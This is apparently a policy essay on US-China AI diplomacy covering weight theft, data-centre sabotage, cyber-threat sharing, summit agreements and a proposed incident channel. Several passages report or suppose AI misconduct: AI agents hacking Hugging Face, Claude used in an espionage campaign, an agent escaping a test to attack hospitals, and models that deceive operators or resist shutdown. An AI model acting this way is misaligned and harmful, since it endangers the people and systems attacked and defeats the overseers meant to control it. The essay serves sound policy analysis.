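A pledge for AI would have to drop the test of commercial intent. The same model weights could help a company sell software and an army plan an attack, so a government caught with stolen weights could always claim it took them for national security. A workable text would name the protected items, such as weights and unpublished training methods, and forbid taking them for any purpose. It would also require each government to investigate its own companies and contractors when the other government produced evidence against them.

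This would require the United States to give up more than the 2015 pledge did, because American intelligence agencies would have to stop stealing Chinese AI for security purposes. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had penetrated the headquarters of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, and obtained some of its source code. Still, China would give up much more. American companies keep their best models secret, while many of the best Chinese ones are free to download, so there is less in China worth stealing. Beijing would want something in return, perhaps better access to chips, and Washington is unlikely to offer that to a government it accuses of theft.

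For data centres, the pledge would need to ban planting hidden access as well as causing damage, or it would repeat the weakness that Volt Typhoon exposed. Governments could start by listing their largest AI data centres as critical infrastructure, since the UN norms let each state decide what counts. A list would also reveal targets to the other side, though this matters little for the very largest sites, which satellites can already see. Strategists who want to use the threat of sabotage to deter a dangerous AI project would oppose any such ban.

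### How would anyone catch a violation?

The theft of model weights is easiest to catch while it is happening. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights and judged that developers could not yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states.

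The chances of detecting a successful theft depend on what the thief does with the model. If a company releases it, researchers can compare its weights or answers with the original's. If an intelligence agency runs it quietly on its own computers, there may be nothing to find. A pledge not to steal models would be better at discouraging theft for commercial use than theft for military use, which is more dangerous.

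Sabotage could be harder still to recognise, because training runs for large models often go wrong anyway. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and blamed most of them on hardware. An attacker who caused a few more might go unnoticed. Engineers who cannot explain a ruined training run may also wrongly suspect a rival. An intrusion may not involve any government. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese developer, Chinese officials might well have blamed the US government.

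Governments would therefore need a way to present evidence before they accuse each other in public. Intelligence agencies are reluctant to show a rival how they caught it, and without the evidence the rival can deny the accusation, as China did in September. Evidence from companies is easier to share. In 2013 Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, published a detailed account of one Chinese army unit's hacking, which the American government could discuss openly. AI developers hold similar records of suspicious accounts and traffic, and a joint technical group could examine these without seeing secret intelligence.

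A non-theft pledge would not stop the race, and its effect on the pace is hard to predict. American developers could slow down for safety work if they knew that their models would not leak, and Chinese developers would lose a shortcut. But if China were cut off from American technology, it might conclude that it was about to fall behind for good, which is when it would be most tempted to attack. Washington would therefore have more reason to offer the promise not to attack data centres at the same time, along with some legitimate access to the technology China could no longer copy.

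## What can rivals safely tell each other about AI and cyber threats?

Promises between governments do not bind criminal gangs, which now also use AI to break into networks. The United States and China would both be safer if their defenders heard about such attacks sooner. But much of the information that helps defenders repair a system would also help someone attack it, and each government suspects the other would be the attacker.

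In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

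By April 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not release the model to the public but gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

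Attacks using AI became common in the autumn. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers paired automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. A week later, more alarmed, it published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

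On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers using AI had been targeting governments, police forces and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not name any culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

### Why criminals threaten both governments

Banks, hospitals and power companies in the United States and China run much of the same software, so a flaw in Linux is a problem for both countries. The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed how far the damage can spread. The NSA had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years to use it for spying. Unknown hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. A month later, somebody used the tool to lock computers in about 150 countries, which disrupted British hospitals, Chinese universities and the payment systems at Chinese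 petrol stations. The American government blamed North Korea. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many users had not installed it.

Governments can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, but criminal gangs have no cities or power stations to threaten. A gang's attack can also start a crisis between states if investigators mistake it for a government's. Cybercrime is also growing. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints of crimes involving AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

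Chinese leaders are also worried about AI incidents. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, point out that President Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The US and Chinese governments already work together against some kinds of crime, and China's official account of the November summit, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions cooperation on narcotics and telecoms crime.

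Sharing is difficult because criminals and government hackers are hard to tell apart. The FBI says that both use ARTEX, the automated tool behind many of this autumn's attacks, and some hackers work for a government by day and for themselves at night. An American official who tells Chinese police about a suspicious server may therefore be tipping off the people who run it. American officials can still share information, but they should assume that anything they pass to Beijing will reach Chinese intelligence, and Chinese officials should assume the same about Washington.

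### What each kind of information gives away

On that assumption, the useful question is what a hostile reader could do with the information. The answer varies a great deal.

| Information | Benefit to the receiver | Hazard | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Exposes a weakness, or misleads if false | US-Russian notices of missile launches |
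| Threat indicators, such as the addresses of hostile servers | Can block an attack | Attackers learn what defenders have spotted | Public FBI lists |
| Software vulnerabilities | Can repair the software | Can attack anyone who has not repaired it | Private report to the maker, with details published after a fix |
| Test methods for dangerous capabilities | Can find a danger before release | Can use the tests to train a more dangerous model | Joint American and British testing |
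| Safety techniques | Fewer accidents | May also make models more capable | Published research |
| Capability details | Can judge the gap between rivals | May speed up the race or help copying | Data exchanges under arms control treaties, for missiles |

Threat indicators are the easiest to share because sharing them requires no agreement between rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI has published 102 internet addresses linked to ARTEX, which a Chinese bank can block as easily as an American one. The attackers can also read the list and move to new addresses, so such lists go out of date quickly, but moving takes time and money. Indicators obtained by spying are riskier to share, because publishing one may reveal how an agency got it.

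The danger of disclosing a software vulnerability depends mostly on timing. A detailed description of a flaw is close to a set of instructions for an attack before a fix exists, but nearly harmless once most users have installed the fix. Researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and publish later. This works between rival governments because they only have to trust the maker, not each other.

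Anthropic followed the same practice with Mythos, but added a way to prove what it had found. For unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the string if the document is too long or too random to guess. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anybody can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

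A government that found intruders in a data centre could publish a hash of its evidence at once and keep the evidence secret until it was safe to release. This would rebut a later charge that it had made up the evidence during a quarrel. The hash would show only that the evidence existed at the time, so the evidence could still be false.

Waiting until a flaw is repaired before sharing its details is becoming less of a safeguard. Attackers can use the repair to work out roughly where the flaw was, and good AI models shorten the time they need to exploit it. Organisations that take weeks to install updates are exposed for most of that time, whether or not governments share anything.

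A single message can also contain several kinds of information. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts attacking hospitals abroad. Chinese defenders would need to know when the attack started, how to recognise the agent's traffic and how to stop it. They wouldn't need to know how the developer trained the agent or how well it scored on other tasks. Karson and Koh suggest limiting incident notices to technical facts like these and leaving out accusations about who was responsible. As the models of AI races suggested, rivals do best to hold back capability details until sharing them is part of an agreed limit.

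### The locks on nuclear weapons

American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon so that the people holding the weapon cannot set it off without a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. Allied forces had close access to these weapons, and visitors from Congress had been alarmed to find a lone American sentry guarding bombs already loaded on allied aircraft.

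The Soviet Union had its own reasons to fear a rogue officer, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as deadly for Americans as an authorised one. So American officials let the Soviets know that the locks existed and roughly what they did. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962. The Americans withheld the designs, which would have revealed how their warheads were armed and might have helped a thief defeat the locks. Soviet engineers developed their own locks. In 1971 the two governments agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

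The United States gave its ally France more than the idea. Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989) describes how American scientists in the 1970s got around legal limits by listening to French plans and indicating whether the French were on the right track.

American help to China never got that far. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began to exchange visits and work together on guarding nuclear material. Chinese scientists reportedly asked about warhead locks as well, but American officials were reluctant to discuss them. By then the best locks were built into the warhead's design, so a detailed conversation would have touched on secrets on both sides. The laboratory exchanges stopped after May 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs and NATO aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

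In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how rivals can share a safety technology depends on its complexity. A speech can convey a simple idea, but sharing a complicated system requires long contact between specialists who trust each other. AI safety involves both. An American engineer could tell Chinese colleagues in one sentence to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched. But running that test well takes months of practice, and the engineer could not pass on that skill without working closely with them.

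A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, so the Americans had to protect only the secrets of the lock and the warhead. Many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, which is an important weakness in the comparison. One is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which researchers developed partly to keep AI systems doing what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

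### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan's plan, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", takes account of this overlap. The US and China would each reduce the dangers of their own AI because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. They would exchange methods that help, but not negotiate over them. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser controls on chips, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

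MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They suggest starting with a short list of dangers: AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

Sheehan would decide whether to share a technique by comparing how much it improves safety with how much it improves capability. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Sharing the training method behind ChatGPT would have been hard to justify by this test.

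Sheehan does not say how to measure either percentage, and 2 per cent may be more than it sounds. On Epoch AI's index, a 2 per cent gain over GPT-5 is about six weeks of progress. If each technique removed a quarter of the remaining risk of an accident, five would cut that risk by about three-quarters. They would also give China nearly eight months of progress, more than the average American lead. This estimate is crude, because the index's scale is arbitrary and Chinese researchers might find the techniques on their own. But it suggests that officials should keep count of everything they have shared, because trades that are each worthwhile could together give away too much.

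Critics of such exchanges worry most about tests, because a test of a dangerous skill can help developers teach a model that skill. A large set of realistic hacking tasks with automatic scoring shows whether a model is dangerous, but a developer can also have the model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reinforce whatever succeeds. Sheehan concedes that there is a "fine line" here, and would discuss only broad approaches if technical exchanges proved too risky.

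Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States and China could discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But the two countries should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

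This objection matters more when the receiving government wants the skill being tested. Every major power wants better hacking tools, so detailed cyber tests are a poor choice to share, especially while Chinese models are so far behind at hacking. The best tests to share first are those that check whether a model deceives its own operators or resists being shut down. A developer could still misuse them, but would gain little because no government wants a model that behaves that way.

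Rivals may also have less left to reveal to each other than critics suppose. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

Each side could also tell the other about dangers in the other's models. American and British testers could examine Kimi K3 without China's help because Moonshot publishes its weights. If they found a dangerous failure in its safeguards, they could tell Moonshot without disclosing anything about an American model, though Moonshot might infer something about how they tested it. Chinese testers could do much less in return because the best American models are closed.

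Sheehan also expects the conversations themselves to be informative. American officials can't simply trust that China is testing for a danger, but specialists who talk at length can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about it, which gives some idea of what that side will do. This inference needs caution, because understanding a danger enables a government to take precautions but doesn't show that it has. The scientists at Biopreparat, for example, understood the dangers of anthrax very well.

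Unofficial talks carry less risk because the participants usually know fewer secrets. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held such talks on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2026 these led to a Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

### Rules that discourage sharing

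Chinese law makes it harder for the two countries' engineers to warn each other about flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report any vulnerability in their products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also forbids passing unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traced how reports can pass from the ministry's system to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese government hackers were using more previously unknown flaws.

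An American company that tells its Chinese branch about an unrepaired flaw may therefore be telling Chinese intelligence. The rule also affects Chinese engineers who report flaws abroad. In November 2021 an employee of Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside a huge number of programs. The employee followed good practice and reported the flaw to the American non-profit organisation that maintains the software. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

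The United States does not require companies to report every flaw to the government. But when its own agencies find one, a committee decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. China could reasonably ask the United States to change this practice in return for changing its own rule. Neither government is likely to agree, since both use unrepaired flaws to gather intelligence. They might accept a narrower deal in which either government tells the maker at once if it learns that criminals are already using a flaw. By then the flaw is much less useful for spying, because defenders are likely to find it soon anyway.

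American law restricts AI developers more than it restricts people who repair software. Under export rules, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export, even in an office in California. Published research is exempt, so an engineer can sometimes publish information that would need a licence to share privately. The rules on hacking tools also make exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents.

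Washington can tighten the restrictions at short notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A company that has been through this will get legal advice before sending a safety researcher to Beijing.

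Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Admitting an accident can scare customers and help competitors, and a developer that accuses Chinese companies of copying its models is unlikely to volunteer more information to them. By July, Anthropic's programme for repairing software with Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the organisations was Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. When it announced the programme, Anthropic said the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

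Refusing China access to Anthropic's Mythos model is sensible, but it means that software made only by Chinese companies doesn't get checked with Mythos. Criminals with weaker models can still attack that software. Chinese users do benefit when Mythos finds a flaw in Linux, because they get the repair through ordinary updates. Anthropic or the American government could help further by checking some of the Chinese software and sending the results to its makers. American intelligence agencies would probably object, since they may be using the flaws that these checks would find.

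### The protocol on non-state actors

The most ambitious proposal so far was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He was not offering an equal partnership. Lawder, reporting for Reuters, quotes him as saying that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to "stifle innovation". According to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, he also said Washington would start from "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world".

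Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI, which committed China to less than a protocol would. The dialogue had not started by late July. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although the Americans announced plans for an incident channel.

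By November Bessent was describing more modest cooperation. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. There is no public sign of a text on keeping models from non-state actors.

The proposal had a basic problem because anybody can already download most Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies publish their models so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them, and that Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. The US government also encourages open models. Yet the NCSC sees attackers using open models, among others, and no government can recall a model after its release. A protocol that covered only theft would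 protect closed American models while leaving criminals free to use open ones that are, by general measures, about four months behind.

The protocol might therefore have given defenders a few months to repair their software each time a model with new abilities appeared. That delay would be useful, and would probably be longer for hacking, where Kimi K3 was much further behind. A ban on open models would give defenders more time, but neither government wants one. More realistically, each country could require its developers to test a model for dangerous cyber and biological skills before publishing its weights, and to hold back any model that fails. China would mainly have to add these dangers to its existing tests and be willing to stop a release. Neither country would need to inspect the other, because each could download and test the models the other's companies published.

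## What have governments agreed on AI, and would an incident line be used?

The American and Chinese governments have announced several understandings about AI since 2024, including the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described in May 2026. Each government usually gives its own account of them in a sentence or two, and the accounts often differ. None of the understandings provides for inspections, so much depends on whether both governments think they have promised the same thing.

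### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official and a State Department technology envoy led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. Neither team came from a body with both technical skill in frontier models and authority over them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology controls. The talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands.

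In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The promise also doesn't cover the likelier danger that a president orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, since a human would still have made the decision. Neither government has explained how much of the warning and advice leaders receive may come from AI, and neither could check inside the other's command centres anyway.

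At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi uses the phrase more loosely than arms control specialists do. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he describes a relationship in which cooperation comes first, competition stays within limits and the two sides manage their differences. Liu compared the two governments' official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

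China listed an AI dialogue among the formal results of Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing, but Washington issued no matching statement. Asia Society took this as an early sign that American institutions were less ready for such a dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were also uncertain what the new channels would deliver.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

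The US proposed the alert system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the discussion left out export controls on chips. The meeting was part of a round of trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Leaving out chips avoided the kind of bargaining over safety that Sheehan had warned against, but it also left China's main grievance unaddressed. On 24 September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

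The governments published their accounts of the summit on 25 and 26 September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the Chinese wording. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. If so, the Chinese government did not use the agreed name in its account the next day.

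The name could matter in a dispute. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best human minds, while Trump uses it for AI in general. A later administration could use the researchers' definition to argue that a faulty drone or an ordinary hacking tool was never an "SI incident".

Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if its own models were involved in a serious incident. Taken literally, that covers a government's warnings about its own country's AI but not questions about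 an attack of unknown origin.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Chinese officials were vague about the dialogue afterwards. On 28 September the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, and stressed the United Nations' central role in governing it, Xinhua reported. On 8 October a reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a spokesperson, suggested asking the responsible department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn. The meeting was still due in mid-November, and it is unclear whether it has taken place.

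Asia Society thinks disorganisation is a large part of the problem. The American government's best testers of AI models work at CAISI, which has no power over the models' release, while the agencies with more power know less about testing. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days. Bessent has to manage the talks with a small staff, at a department that doesn't usually handle AI. In China the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models. Asia Society expects that working arrangements will take at least one to two years.

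But the same two governments began planning a joint Board of Trade after the May summit, and the White House said it was operating by late September. They can evidently set up a new body in four months when both presidents want one, so low priority explains the slow AI talks at least as well as disorganisation does. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, suggests that both governments may like to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them more to announce at a summit, makes them look responsible and delays binding rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

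### What did Trump and Xi promise in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In Xinhua's account, Xi wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions.

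These are three different promises. "Any military decisions" would cover the guns on warships that can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too late. "Major military operation" would exclude those guns, but it would also exclude a drone that sank a single patrol boat. Xi's phrase covers civilian AI as well and sets no specific requirement for armies.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" is probably the hardest word to pin down. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI is involved, but may be doing little more than pressing a button. Neither side could check whether the other was complying, because engineers can remove the approval step from a drone with a software update, which satellite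 images would not show. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that, by Trump's account, the leaders talked about superintelligence without discussing a definition.

The understanding could still be a useful starting point. If officers from both countries met to compare what they mean by human involvement, each side would learn something about when the other's weapons fire on their own, which matters to anyone who has to sail near those weapons.

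The US government meanwhile kept competing with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The reported agenda is final tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

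### Larger groups of states

The Netherlands and South Korea also tried to set rules for military AI, through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The states with the most advanced military AI stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

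The United States launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to test their systems, to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These precautions are sensible for any army, but many of the endorsing states are American allies, and a misunderstanding over a drone is unlikely to lead to war between the United States and an ally.

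American and Chinese diplomats have found it easier to agree at the United Nations, as long as they avoid military uses. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's.

Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Since the United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, the compact could reach the states that did not join the A Coruña declaration. Negotiators would probably have to keep it general to get all three to sign.

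### What else could rivals agree to?

Researchers were listing confidence-building measures for AI before ChatGPT appeared. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the case for them in *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (2021), as a way to lower the risk of accidental conflict from military AI. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop that discussed six:

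- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of what a model can do and how it fails
- watermarks and other proof of where an image or recording came from
- joint exercises and joint attempts to make models misbehave
- shared data and tests

Companies could do several of these without waiting for a treaty. Watermarks, for example, might help officials spot a fake video of a general ordering an attack, although a careful forger would use a tool that doesn't add one.

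Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests copying a 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Under an AI version, the two sides would warn each other about serious accidents, on a new hotline or an existing one. They could also give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Notice of training runs is the riskiest part because a rival learns how fast the sender is moving, and in some models of AI races that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

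An incidents agreement for autonomous military systems would be closer to something that has already worked. America's National Security Commission on AI proposed one based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model. The need was clear in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and kept it for five days. Seizing a drone is less provocative than seizing a crew, so commanders may take risks with drones that they would not take with people.

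Under such an agreement, uncrewed craft might have to identify themselves by lights or radio signals and stay a minimum distance from crewed ships. The owner would have to report quickly if it lost control of one. Officers from both sides would meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The weak point is the software, because the 1972 rules relied on captains who understood them and wanted to stay alive, while a drone boat follows its programming. Nobody can be sure how it will behave near another country's drone boats, because the two navies have never tested them together.

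Kimmel asked 13 specialists to rate 12 topics for official talks by feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six came from unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Four topics scored highest on feasibility and value combined: AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample is small and consists of Kimmel's contacts and people they recommended. Still, the former officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they had experienced more failed negotiations.

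The measures in the table below are meant to make accidents and war less likely, but none of them would stop the race or slow it much.

| Measure | What it would do | Main weakness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rules out a launch ordered by AI | Neither side can check | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military action | Rules out fully automatic attacks | No definition, no checks | Bessent described it in November |
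| Incident channel | Warns of serious AI accidents | May go unanswered | Both sides agreed to it in September but have published no rules |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Makes encounters with drones safer | Software may break the rules | Proposal only |
| Notice of major training runs | Reduces surprise | Tells a rival the pace of work | Proposal only |
| Exchange of testing methods | Helps each side find dangers | Some tests can teach dangerous skills | Bessent expects it |
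| Crisis exercises | Give officials practice | Officials may stay away | Unofficial simulations only |

### How the incident channel might work

The most detailed plans for an incident channel come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which malfunction, hacking, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

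The definition fits a runaway AI agent that attacks hospitals. It is harder to apply to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, since nobody's life was in danger. It would be harder still to apply to this autumn's attacks with the hacking tool ARTEX, because they were many separate break-ins rather than a single event. Elmgren and Koh also want the two governments to talk urgently if criminals steal the weights of a powerful model and spread them around the world. Such a theft may hurt nobody for weeks, so officials would do well to name it in the definition.

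In one version of the plan, the State Department would run the American side, as it already does for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and CAISI would supply the technical staff. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider putting the Cyberspace Administration in charge, so that warnings reach technical experts at once. That looks like the better choice, because a diplomat would lose time looking for an engineer in an emergency.

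They propose three tiers of use, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Governments might exchange general lessons every month, notify each other within hours of an incident, and work together on a response only if both sides want to.

The routine exchanges matter because an unused line is likely to fail when it is needed. Operators of the US-Soviet hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from books. The UN's test of its cyber contacts gave them a day to reply to an email, which would be far too slow for dealing with an AI agent that can do its damage in minutes.

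Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts, not accusations. The two governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. The line would be easier to agree on because joining it commits neither side to anything, but officials would be unsure what to do when they can't tell whether an act was hostile.

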